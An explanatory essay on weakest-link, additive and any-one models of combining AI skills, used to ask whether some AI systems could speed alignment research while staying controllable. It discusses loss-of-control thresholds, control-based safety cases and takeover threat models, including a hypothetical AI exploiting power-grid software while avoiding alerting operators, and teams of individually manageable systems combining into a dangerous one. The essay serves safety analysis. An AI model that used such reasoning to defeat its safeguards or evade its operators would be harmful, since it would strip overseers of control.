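# Weakest-link and additive models of AI capabilities, and the region of useful but manageable AI

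## What does it mean for an AI's capabilities to combine?

Weakest-link and additive models are competing accounts of how the separate skills of an artificial intelligence (AI) system combine to determine what it can achieve. Current AI systems have very uneven skills, and whether an uneven system could do catastrophic harm or valuable research depends on how its strengths and weaknesses combine. The result may require every skill on some list, so that one gap blocks it. Alternatively, strength in one skill may make up for weakness in another, or one outstanding skill may be enough alone. This matters to people who hope to use AI to make AI safe, because they need systems that are good enough to help with the research but too limited, in some respect, to overpower the people using them.

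### Skills, profiles and jaggedness

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how humans might lose control of AI systems, defines a system's *capabilities* as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, which may be more than it shows in ordinary use. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a formal paper on AI systems with many components, defines a capability more widely as any functional ability to transform information, whether it resides in an AI model, a software tool or a process with human help. The wider definition raises the question of whose abilities to count when a model works with people and tools.

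A *capability profile* lists a system's levels on several separate skills as numbers. If 5 stands for a human professional, a profile of 9 for programming, 8 for biology and 2 for long-term planning describes a system far above professionals in the first two skills and below them in planning. Researchers call such a profile *jagged*. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. It reports that several leading models of 2024 answered about half of the questions in GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

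*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives more examples. In a 2025 comparison, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on machine-learning research tasks with a two-hour limit, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Examples like these date quickly because particular gaps close as models improve. People also find it difficult to predict what an AI model can and cannot do, as Mineault (2026) notes in *Cognitive Dark Matter*.

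A single number for an AI system's general level, such as an average score, hides its weak areas. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, so an engineer who allows spans of up to 6 metres and checks only the average would approve the bridge, even though 8-metre spans make up most of its length.

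Toner thinks the unevenness may last. Some tasks, such as business strategy, lack a clear signal of success for training, and some jobs depend on knowledge that doesn't fit into a text prompt, such as which colleague to call. People who expect the gaps to vanish reply that once AI systems automate AI research, they will fill in whatever they are still bad at. Toner allows that this may be right.

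### Danger thresholds and the hope for useful, manageable AI

A *danger threshold* is the level of one or more skills at which a catastrophe becomes a realistic possibility. Nobody can yet locate one precisely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reports that several AI companies have thresholds for skills that plausibly bear on loss of control, such as AI research and development, but that these thresholds rely on different proxy measures. It adds that loss of control might also come from a combination of capabilities. Separate thresholds for each skill could miss that.

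Whether an AI system is manageable depends on its safeguards as well as its skills. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that a developer could give for a system's safety: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures are strong enough to prevent one, the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or (for much more powerful systems) credible AI advisors vouch for it. From here on, a system is *manageable* if inability or control is enough to show that it is safe. A system that could defeat its safeguards, and is safe only because it does not try, is not manageable in this sense. Better safeguards raise the level of danger at which a system stops being manageable.

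Manageable systems matter because they could help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI systems, which then help more. If AI labour drives this loop while alignment research still depends on human labour, he expects capabilities to outrun people's ability to make them safe, at least if the alignment problem is fairly hard and developers do not hold back. So he wants AI labour used for safety too, ideally in what he calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the countermeasures in place, have no option of disempowering humanity.

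The *useful region* consists of the profiles good enough to speed up alignment research substantially, and the *band* consists of the profiles in that region that are also manageable.

Carlsmith is far from sure that the sweet spot exists. Systems able to help that much might already be able to take over, or the sweet spot might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they get much done. Some people go further and think AI labour will remain some mixture of unhelpful and unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith attributes a version of this view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants cognitively enhanced humans to do that work.

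Carlsmith's diagrams treat capability as one line. A commenter under the essay called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith answered that he had tried more complicated schemes and preferred the simple one. On a line, the only question is whether AI becomes useful or dangerous first. But some systems have no sensible place on the line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would have high autonomy and intelligence but pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because its abilities are so narrow.

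When skills are treated separately, whether there is a band of useful but manageable AI depends on two *requirement lists*, the skills that count towards danger and the skills that count towards useful research, and on how the skills in each list combine. The two lists can differ, and different kinds of danger may have different lists. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people can cause severe harm by misusing a system with little autonomy. Autonomy therefore belongs on the list for an AI that acts against its developers, but may not belong on the list for misuse.

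### Three rules for combining skills

Suppose a team runs an obstacle course and the clock stops only when its slowest member finishes. Making the fastest runner faster doesn't improve the team's time. In a javelin contest, only an athlete's best throw counts, so a terrible throw does no harm. In a decathlon, judges add up points from ten events, so a good long jump can make up for a poor shot put.

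An AI system's skills can combine in the same ways. Under the *weakest-link rule*, the lowest skill on the requirement list determines the result, so the system needs every skill on the list (a logical AND). Under the *any-one rule*, the highest skill determines the result, so one skill above its threshold is enough (a logical OR). Under the *additive rule*, the result is the sum of the skills, each weighted by how much it counts.

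An exam with three papers, each marked out of 100, shows how the rules differ. The examiner could require at least 45 in every paper, at least 150 in total, or at least 90 in at least one paper.

| Marks in the three papers | Weakest-link: 45 in every paper | Additive: 150 in total | Any-one: 90 in some paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 40, 20 | fail | pass (155) | pass |
| 55, 50, 50 | pass | pass (155) | fail |
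| 46, 46, 46 | pass | fail (138) | fail |
| 95, 10, 10 | fail | fail (115) | pass |

People often say "additive" when they mean that any one skill suffices. The candidate with 95, 40 and 20 passes on both readings, which may be why the two are easy to mix up. The candidate with 55, 50 and 50 passes under a sum but fails if one high score is required. If an AI's danger is a weighted sum of its skills, a system with no alarming skill can still be over the threshold because it is fairly good at hacking, persuasion and planning together. If any one skill suffices, the same system is below the threshold, and evaluators can safely check one skill at a time.

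In an additive model, whether one skill can be enough by itself depends on its weight and on how high it can go. An exam candidate can't get 150 marks from a single paper marked out of 100. But AI skills have no obvious ceiling at human level, so an extreme enough skill with a decent weight could reach the required total by itself.

Notation makes the confusion worse. Sienicki and Sienicki write one route to catastrophe as a row of properties joined by plus signs, and warn that the signs denote a combination of properties, "not numerical addition". In the capability graphs that *Safety is Non-Compositional* criticises, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is sufficient for getting the second. Several arrows into the same capability therefore express the any-one rule, and the graph has no direct way to show that two capabilities are jointly necessary. Mapping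 dangerous capabilities this way excludes the weakest-link rule, whatever the evidence.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The vocabulary comes from economics. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer questioned the usual assumption that the amount of a public good, which everyone in a community shares, is the sum of what individuals contribute. In his best-known counterexample, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant of the low-lying island of Anarchia builds a stretch of dyke. The sea floods the whole island once it gets over the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines everyone's protection. Hirshleifer called the opposite case, in which only the largest contribution counts, "best shot". Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three cases with the defence of a city. The strength of a wall may depend on the total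 effort of its builders or on its lowest point, or there may be several walls of which only the highest matters. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures of these cases.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, describes one way to mix the additive and weakest-link models. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them up with a weight for each rank. Equal weights give the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest link. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest give something in between, where every contribution helps and the low ones help most.

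Varian also showed that as more people share the work, reliability rises if total effort counts and falls if the weakest link counts. Similarly, adding a skill to a list of requirements can lower the minimum but not raise it, and can raise the maximum but not lower it. So an analyst who applies the weakest-link rule to danger should worry somewhat less after discovering another necessary skill, while one who applies the any-one rule should worry more after discovering another sufficient skill.

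Brooks objects to the island story on the grounds that an inhabitant can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. This costs more, but his protection no longer depends on the neighbour's. Likewise, a skill is a true weakest link only if there is no way around it, and AI systems may have ways around some of their gaps. Toner expects combinations of humans and AI to stay important for quite a long time because people can make up for AI's weaknesses. This clearly helps research, but it also means that a missing skill offers less protection against danger if the system can get that skill from a tool or a person.

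*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) gives a softer version of the weakest-link model, for production processes with many tasks where a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because a cold launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer measures a worker's skill at a task by the share of the product's value that survives the worker's performance, and he multiplies the shares together. With ten tasks and a share of 0.95 on each, about 60% of the value survives. With nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.5, about 46% does. The bad task causes most of the loss, but perfecting the other nine would still raise the surviving value to 50%, whereas under a strict minimum it would change nothing.

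Arguments about AI often draw on two features of Kremer's model. First, within a single chain of tasks, several less skilled workers can't replace a skilled one, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Second, a firm gains most from putting a skilled worker in the one remaining task when its workers in all the other tasks are already skilled. This suggests that closing the last gap in an AI's otherwise strong capabilities could cause a sudden jump in its overall performance. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. It is zero for the strict weakest-link rule, one for Kremer's product and infinite for a weighted sum.

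### Combining events is a different question

A similar-sounding debate is about the events that lead to a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive risk model as one in which the disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it can be no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable one. The standard conjunctive example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which breaks its argument into six conditions, including that powerful planning systems will be feasible to build by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that it will be hard to build them without an unintended drive for power. The standard disjunctive example is Nate Soares, who thinks that most paths lead to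 ruin and that avoiding it takes many things going right. Real cases can mix the two, as when a disaster follows either from two conditions together or from a third alone.

These conditions are about events in the world, such as what people build, what incentives they have, and whether safeguards fail, while the rules for skills are about what a single system can do. Carlsmith's report contains both. The systems in his first condition must outperform people at tasks that matter for gaining power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough for those plans to work. Requiring all three is a weakest-link claim about a system, and it forms part of a conjunctive claim about events.

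The skills that make an AI dangerous can combine differently from the events that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that an AI needs only skill at designing pathogens to be dangerous. A catastrophe would still require someone to misuse the AI, the safeguards to fail and the pathogen to spread. Now suppose that a takeover requires planning, hacking and persuasion, and that dozens of developers build systems with all three skills over twenty years. A failure at any one developer is then enough for a takeover.

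The number of conditions settles little in either debate. If disaster requires ten independent conditions, each with a probability of 99%, the chance of disaster is still about 90%. Likewise, a long list of necessary skills offers little protection if AI systems already have nearly all of them.

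## What shape does each rule give the region of useful but manageable AI?

Let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be an AI system's levels on the n skills of a requirement list. The weakest-link rule takes the minimum of these levels, the any-one rule takes the maximum, and the additive rule takes the weighted sum w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ. Hirshleifer suggests that, among people, the minimum tends to apply where every contributor has a veto over the total, and the maximum where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance that anybody's effort might win. For an AI system, the corresponding question is whether lacking one skill is enough to cause failure or whether one strong skill is enough for success.

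### One formula for the three rules

All three rules are cases of a single formula:

(w₁c₁ʳ + w₂c₂ʳ + … + wₙcₙʳ)^(1/r)

For a chosen number r, the formula raises each level to the power r, multiplies each result by its weight, adds the products and takes the r-th root. With r = 1, the powers and the root change nothing, so the result is the weighted sum. With a large r, the highest level accounts for most of the total. At r = 10, for example, a level of 9 becomes about 3.5 billion and a level of 7 only about 0.3 billion. *Sketching stochastic valuation functions* (2022), which uses the formula to value sets of items, describes this shift towards the largest item. As r grows without limit, the result approaches the highest level.

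Raising numbers to a negative power reverses their order, so 2 to the power −3 is 1/8, while 9 to the power −3 is only 1/729. The lowest level then has the most influence on the result, and as r goes to minus infinity the formula approaches the minimum. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) used the formula to connect Hirshleifer's two extremes with the ordinary sum, and called the cases in between "weaker link" and "better shot".

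If a system has skill levels of 9, 7, 2 and 2, and each skill has a weight of 1/4, the additive model gives the plain average.

| r | Result for (9, 7, 2, 2) | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| minus infinity | 2 (minimum) | 0 |
| −1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 (average) | infinite |
| 2 | 5.9 | no useful value |
| 3 | 6.5 | no useful value |
| infinity | 9 (maximum) | no useful value |

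If the weights add up to 1, the result never falls as r rises. An even profile, such as 5 in every skill, gives the same result for every r, so the choice of rule matters only for uneven profiles. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a preprint on how much companies gain from AI, scored ten firms on several dimensions and combined the scores by minimum, by weighted average and by the formula with r = −5. All three rankings matched the firms' profit margins equally well, because none of the firms had a score near zero. In a larger simulation that included three invented firms with one very weak dimension, the weighted average's estimates of value differed from the formula's by 35–60%, while the minimum's differed by at most 8%. The example shows where the methods disagree, but ten firms are too few to show which method is right.

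*An Application of Hölder's Inequality to Economics* (Otterson, 2020) gives the elasticity of substitution as 1/(1 − r) for r up to 1. The elasticity measures how much the mix of inputs shifts when one becomes more expensive relative to another. If programmers' pay rises by 1% relative to testers' pay and the elasticity is 0.5, the cheapest way to produce the same output uses about 0.5% fewer programmers per tester. The formula for combining the levels is undefined at r = 0 because it contains 1/r, but as r approaches zero the result approaches a product of the levels, each raised to the power of its weight. With equal weights, this ranks profiles in the same order as Kremer's product. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) applies these terms to the tasks in an economy.

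When the elasticity is below one, a weak skill limits the whole system's score. With two equally weighted skills and r = −1, for example, a system with 3 in its weak skill can never score more than 6, however good it is at the other. At an elasticity of one or more, enough strength in one skill can make up for any weakness short of zero in another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets the elasticity at 0.61 for the tasks of AI research, so in its model the tasks that only humans can do cap research output, no matter how much labour AI supplies.

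For r above 1, the expression 1/(1 − r) is negative, and Cornes and Hartley call it a negative elasticity. It approaches zero from below as r grows toward the any-one rule, and from above as r falls toward the weakest-link rule. Because these opposite rules have nearly the same elasticity, it is a poor guide beyond the additive case. Economists usually restrict r to 1 or less, and estimating r under that restriction excludes the any-one rule whatever the data show.

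Skill levels also lack a natural unit. One evaluator might measure a skill by the length in minutes of the tasks a system can complete, and another by how many times that length has doubled. Adding doublings amounts to multiplying minutes, so a rule that is additive on the second scale is a product on the first. The minimum and maximum don't have this problem if each skill has its own threshold, because a system above a threshold in minutes is also above it in doublings. The weights lose their influence at both extremes of r, so differences between skills have to enter through the thresholds. A simple way to do this is to divide each level by its threshold before applying the formula.

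### Chains and independent routes

The rules have counterparts for probabilities. If a plan has n steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses this formula for the chance that an AI agent completes the same task several times in a row. If any one of n independent routes is enough to reach a goal, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses this formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

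A chain of ten steps succeeds about 35% of the time if each step has a 0.9 probability of success, and about 90% of the time if each has 0.99, as with the ten conditions for disaster. Unreliability matters less when a system has several independent routes to success. Ten routes that each have a 0.1 probability of working give a 65% chance that at least one works. Chains and independent routes can also combine, as when a system gets several attempts at the same chain. With three independent attempts, the system that succeeds 35% of the time would succeed at least once about 72% of the time.

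Tests of AI agents report both kinds of number. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents that deal with customers, introduced a score for succeeding on all of k attempts, alongside the older score for succeeding on at least one. The two scores can differ greatly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, scored 93.89% when one success in 20 was enough and 17.60% when all 20 had to succeed.

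Results from the same test show that the simple formulas can be very inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.31% on a single attempt and 46.89% when it had to succeed on all 20 attempts. If it had an independent 58.31% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 only about 0.002% of the time. It must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and others seldom. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, reports an extreme case. On one class of tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same score for at least one success in three attempts as for three out of three, so extra attempts did not help.

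A thousand copies of an AI system that lack the same skill are not a thousand independent routes, so 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would exaggerate both how dangerous and how useful they are. Similarly, pⁿ can understate the chance of completing a chain if a system that manages the first step is likely to manage the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that estimates of both scores assume interchangeable attempts, which is reasonable if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. That is often true of a failed experiment in a simulation, but not of a failed break-in that sets off an alarm. Repeated attempts at research are also worth much less if nobody can tell which one succeeded, which is why *τ-bench* associates the at-least-one score with tasks that are easy to check, such as code that comes with tests.

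### Drawing the regions for two skills

Suppose that only two skills matter, programming and planning, and that each AI system is a point on a graph with programming on the horizontal axis and planning on the vertical axis. Suppose also that the danger threshold is 6. A system reaches it by scoring at least 6 in both skills under the weakest-link rule, averaging at least 6 under the additive rule, or scoring at least 6 in either skill under the any-one rule.

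Under the weakest-link rule, the dangerous systems fill the corner of the graph where programming and planning both exceed 6. The manageable systems fill the rest, an L-shape with endless arms. One arm runs to the right along the bottom of the graph, where a system can be arbitrarily good at programming as long as its planning stays under 6. The other arm runs up the left side.

Under the additive rule, the manageable systems fill the triangle below a straight line from 12 on one axis to 12 on the other. A system with no planning ability becomes dangerous once its programming score reaches 12. Under the any-one rule, the manageable systems fill a box with sides of 6, and a high enough score in either skill puts a system outside it.

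Otterson describes how the border changes across the whole range of r. It starts as the sharp inner corner of the L, becomes a smooth curve that bends towards the origin, straightens at r = 1, then bulges outwards and finally squares off into the corner of the box.

The useful systems lie beyond a border of the same kind. If useful research needs both skills, these systems fill a corner that extends up and to the right without end. If the skills add up, the systems fill everything beyond a sloping line. If either skill is enough, they fill everything outside a box. The band of useful but manageable systems is the overlap between this shape and the manageable one.

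### The nine combinations

The three possible rules for danger and three for usefulness give nine combinations. The conditions in the following table are derived here from the definitions, not taken from the literature. They assume that the same two or more skills count toward both danger and usefulness, that skill levels start at zero and have no upper limit, and that every threshold and weight is above zero. A system is useful when it reaches the usefulness threshold and manageable while it stays below the danger threshold.

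For the weakest-link and any-one rules, uᵢ is the level of skill i required for usefulness, and dᵢ is the level at which that skill counts as dangerous. For the additive rule, a system is useful if its skill levels, weighted by bᵢ, add up to at least U, and dangerous if they add up to at least D when weighted by aᵢ. Each cell gives the condition for the band to contain at least one possible system.

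| | Usefulness: weakest-link | Usefulness: additive | Usefulness: any-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger: weakest-link** | uᵢ < dᵢ for at least one skill | always | always |
| **Danger: additive** | a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ < D | bᵢ/aᵢ > U/D for at least one skill | aᵢuᵢ < D for at least one skill |
| **Danger: any-one** | uᵢ < dᵢ for every skill | b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ > U | uᵢ < dᵢ for at least one skill |

The two cells marked "always" are the optimistic cases in the table. If danger requires both programming and planning but strong programming alone can make a system useful, a developer can raise programming until the system is useful while keeping planning below its danger threshold. This works however high the usefulness threshold is and however low the danger threshold is.

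The opposite case, where any one skill can make a system dangerous but usefulness requires all of them, is the most demanding. The region is a box in which every skill lies between its usefulness threshold and its danger threshold. If those thresholds are 4 and 6 for both programming and planning, a system must score between 4 and 6 in both. If ten skills count toward both usefulness and danger, all ten must fall within their ranges at once, and the region is empty if even one skill becomes dangerous before it becomes useful.

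If danger and usefulness both follow the weakest-link rule, the region exists as long as at least one skill becomes dangerous at a higher level than it becomes useful. Suppose that planning is useful at 4 and dangerous at 6, while every other skill becomes dangerous exactly when it becomes useful. A system with planning at 5 is then manageable however strong its other skills are, and it is useful if they all reach their usefulness thresholds. If danger and usefulness both follow the any-one rule, the region exists under the same condition but is smaller. Planning at 5 makes the system useful, but the system is manageable only if every other skill stays below its danger threshold.

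When usefulness and danger are both sums, each unit of a skill adds to both. A developer does best by putting everything into the skill that adds the most usefulness per unit of danger, and the region exists if this makes a system useful before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a system is dangerous at a total of 8, with programming and planning weighted equally, and useful at a total of 12. If the two skills also count equally towards usefulness, every useful system is dangerous. If programming counts double towards usefulness, a system with 7 in programming and 0 in planning has a usefulness of 14 and a danger of 7, so it is in the region.

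The remaining cells come from testing the most favourable profile. With additive danger and weakest-link usefulness, this is a system that meets each usefulness threshold exactly, because any other useful system is at least as dangerous. With additive danger and any-one usefulness, it is a specialist that reaches the usefulness threshold in one skill and has zero in the rest. With any-one danger and additive usefulness, it is an all-rounder that stays just below the danger threshold in every skill. A developer should therefore want a lopsided system with one very weak skill if danger follows the weakest-link rule, but a system without any outstanding strength if it follows the any-one rule.

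A band is easier to find when usefulness and danger require different lists of skills. If danger follows the weakest-link rule and one skill counts only towards danger, keeping that skill below its threshold lets every other skill rise freely, whichever rule usefulness follows. Under the any-one rule, a skill that counts only towards usefulness removes a constraint, because the condition "for every skill" then applies only to the shared skills. Under additive danger, such a skill has a danger weight of zero, so if usefulness is also additive, raising it makes a system more useful without making it more dangerous.

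The common formula also covers softer versions of the rules. Suppose that danger and usefulness depend on the same skills, with the same threshold and the same weights, which add up to 1. A band then exists exactly when r is higher for usefulness than for danger, because a higher r gives an uneven profile a higher result. This means that strong skills make up for weak ones more easily in research than in causing a catastrophe. If the usefulness threshold is lower than the danger threshold, an even profile between the two is in the band under all nine combinations. If it is higher, only uneven profiles can be in the band, and how much unevenness helps depends on the elasticities. If danger has an elasticity below one and usefulness has an elasticity of at least one, some lopsided system is always in the band. For example, suppose danger follows the formula with r = −1 and has a threshold of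 4, while usefulness is an average with a threshold of 10. A system with 20 in one skill and 2 in the other has a usefulness of 11 but a danger of only about 3.6, so it is in the band.

### Three systems compared

Suppose three AI systems are each scored on four skills: experiment work, research judgement, persuasion and network intrusion. A system substantially speeds up alignment research if it scores at least 6 on both experiment work and research judgement. It stops being manageable if the minimum, average or maximum of its four scores reaches 6, depending on the rule.

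| System | Profile | Useful? | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Dangerous under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5, 5, 5) | no | 5 | 5 | 5 | no rule |
| B | (9, 7, 2, 2) | yes | 2 | 5 | 9 | any-one only |
| C | (9, 9, 6, 6) | yes | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | all three rules |

Only system B's classification depends on the rule. Under the weakest-link and additive rules, B is the kind of system people hope to use for alignment research, but under the any-one rule its skill at experiment work is enough to make it too dangerous. A and B have the same average, but only B helps with the research.

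Under the weakest-link rule, B would stay manageable even if its experiment work rose from 9 to 90, because its minimum would still be 2. Under the additive rule, B would become dangerous when its experiment work reached 13. That threshold also depends on the equal weights. If the two research skills had danger weights of 0.4 each and the other two had 0.1 each, B's danger would already be 6.8. With equal weights and the common formula, B's danger reaches 6 when r is a little above 2, so B can be a problem even if danger doesn't strictly follow the any-one rule.

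Better safeguards raise the danger threshold. In Varian's model of attack and defence, a system's chance of failing depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's, so extra defence offsets some extra strength in attack. If the threshold rises from 6 to 8, system C becomes manageable under the weakest-link and additive rules, but under the any-one rule both B and C stay dangerous until the threshold rises above 9.

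The requirement list matters as much as the rule. If danger depends only on persuasion and network intrusion, B's maximum falls to 2 and B is manageable even under the any-one rule, while C is still dangerous under all three rules. The published lists don't settle which version is right. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the International AI Safety Report mentions persuasion and offensive hacking, but also scheming, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) and general research and development. If general research ability counts towards danger, a system that is good at alignment research has some of the abilities that would make it dangerous. The *Playbook* adds that even where lists agree on a capability, experts disagree about which narrower abilities it includes.

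There may also be several lists of required skills, one for each kind of harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that not every harm requires excellence in many areas, that a narrow skill can have large consequences through a powerful interface, and that several moderate skills can be effective together in a suitable workflow. The last two cases are close to the any-one and additive rules, and each rule may be right for a different harm. A system is manageable only if it is manageable for every kind of harm. Suppose that one harm needs all four skills at 6 and another needs only persuasion at 6. A system with the profile (9, 9, 7, 2) can't cause the first harm because it is poor at hacking, but it can cause the second. When there are many harms, a weakest-link rule for each one therefore becomes partly an any-one rule, and each additional list can shrink the band but never widen it.

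### Averages and teams of systems

Under the weakest-link rule, the average of two manageable systems can be dangerous. System B scores (9, 7, 2, 2), and another system, which is excellent at persuasion and intrusion but poor at research, scores (3, 5, 10, 10). Their minimums are 2 and 3, so both are manageable. Their average is (6, 6, 6, 6), which has a minimum of 6 and is dangerous. A developer who moved in a straight line from one profile to the other through a series of small updates would start and finish with a manageable system but have a dangerous one in the middle.

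Under the additive and any-one rules, averaging two manageable systems can't produce a dangerous one. If two systems each have an average below 6, the average of their profiles is also below 6, and if neither has any skill at 6 or above, neither does the profile halfway between them. Cornes and Hartley show that the formula is concave when r is below 1, so a mixture of two profiles scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. When r is above 1, the formula is convex, so the mixture of profiles scores no higher than the mixture of scores. Concavity is a drawback when the formula measures danger, but it helps when the formula measures usefulness. Under the weakest-link rule for usefulness, the average of two useful systems is always useful. Under the any-one rule, it may not be. For example, specialists with (8, 0) and (0, 8) both pass a threshold of 6, but their average of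 (4, 4) doesn't.

If two systems work together and each does the part it is better at, the team has roughly the higher of their two levels in every skill, not the average. System B and the persuader would together have (9, 7, 10, 10), with a minimum of 7. So under the weakest-link rule, two systems that are each manageable because of a gap can form a dangerous team if their gaps are in different skills. This makes the weakest-link rule, which counts the most single systems as manageable, the least reliable of the three for teams. The additive rule has the same problem in a milder form, since the team's average can be higher than either member's. Under the any-one rule, a team's highest skill is no higher than its best member's, so a team of manageable systems stays manageable.

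### When one requirement list contains the other

In one special case, the requirement lists alone determine whether a system can become dangerous or useful first. In this case, danger and usefulness follow the same rule, every skill on both lists has the same threshold (say 6), one list contains every skill on the other plus at least one more, and skills never fall.

| | Weakest-link for both | Any-one for both |
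|---|---|---|
| **Danger list is longer** | Usefulness comes first, or both together | Danger comes first, or both together: no band |
| **Usefulness list is longer** | Danger comes first, or both together: no band | Usefulness comes first, or both together |

Under the weakest-link rule, if danger needs all four skills and useful research needs only the first two, any dangerous system is also useful. The band consists of systems that have both research skills but lack at least one of persuasion and network intrusion. If research instead needs everything that danger needs, plus good judgement, every useful system is dangerous and the band is empty. Under the any-one rule, a longer list offers more ways to qualify, so the order reverses and the outcome with the longer list comes first. Usefulness and danger can arrive at the same time if the last skill to reach 6 is on both lists under the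 weakest-link rule, or if the first to reach 6 is on both lists under the any-one rule.

If danger and usefulness are averages, nested lists don't determine whether a system becomes useful or dangerous first. Let usefulness be the average of the two research skills and danger the average of all four. System B is useful and manageable, averaging 8 for usefulness and 5 for danger. A system with (2, 2, 11, 11) is dangerous but not useful, averaging 2 for usefulness and 6.5 for danger. If the analyst sums the skills instead, the longer list always reaches a given total first, as under the any-one rule, because each extra skill can only increase the sum.

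Mixed rules can be even more restrictive. If danger follows the any-one rule, usefulness follows the weakest-link rule and the thresholds are equal, a single shared skill rules out a band. Any useful system has that skill at 6 or higher, which makes it dangerous under the any-one rule. This happens to system B when the danger list contains all four skills.

The order in which usefulness and danger arrive doesn't determine the time between them, which depends on how fast the remaining skills follow. The order also depends on the thresholds being equal. Suppose that danger needs only research judgement, while useful research needs both research judgement and experiment work. With a threshold of 6 for everything, danger comes first and there is no band. But if research judgement becomes dangerous only at 8, a system with 9 in experiment work and 7 in research judgement is both useful and manageable,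 even though danger still requires fewer skills.

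## Does catastrophic danger need several capabilities at once, or is one enough?

Most arguments about whether danger follows a weakest-link or an additive rule start from imagined plans. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), warnings of human extinction are mostly vague, and few explain step by step how AI systems could get from their current abilities to posing such a threat. The published lists of required skills are therefore educated guesses, and two people who agree about what an AI can do may still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

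### Plans that need several skills

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind argue for the weakest-link rule in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They say that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill and need reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field to work together. A specialist AI that lacks some of these has to rely on people to fill the gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system without large gaps.

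Suppose an AI is excellent at finding flaws in a power grid's software but can't plan more than a few steps ahead. To cause a long blackout, it would also have to decide which flaws to use and when, avoid alerting the operators, and change its plan when an engineer fixes a flaw. Its weak planning makes this hard to do alone. If it needs a person's help with these steps, that person also has a chance to notice what is going on and refuse, but this second protection depends on the helper's good intentions.

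Under a weakest-link rule, each skill can have its own threshold, so a system with uneven skills can still be dangerous. If an attack needs planning at level 3 and hacking at level 8, a system with exactly those levels is dangerous, while a system at level 7 in both is not. Morris and colleagues think that an AI probably needs some minimal memory or planning skill to have much impact, however good it is at mathematics. They leave open whether a moderately good all-round system with a few outstanding strengths could bring risks that people expected only from more advanced AI.

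A weak skill can also make a system more dangerous. Morris and colleagues use the name "Golem Problem" for a system with superhuman ability in a narrow domain but too little common sense to operate safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. None of the three rules allows for this, because under all of them raising a skill never makes a system less dangerous. The simplest fix is to treat accidents as a separate harm. More common sense can then increase the danger of a takeover, because a takeover plan needs it, while reducing the danger of an accident.

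The team offers no measurements to support these arguments. It proposes an index of how uneven a system's skills are and asks for research on how such measures relate to real risks.

### Danger as a combination of properties

Two other proposals also require several properties at once, although most of these aren't skills. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) places the most acute risk in AI that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it handles many tasks that nobody trained it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is strong only in intelligence.

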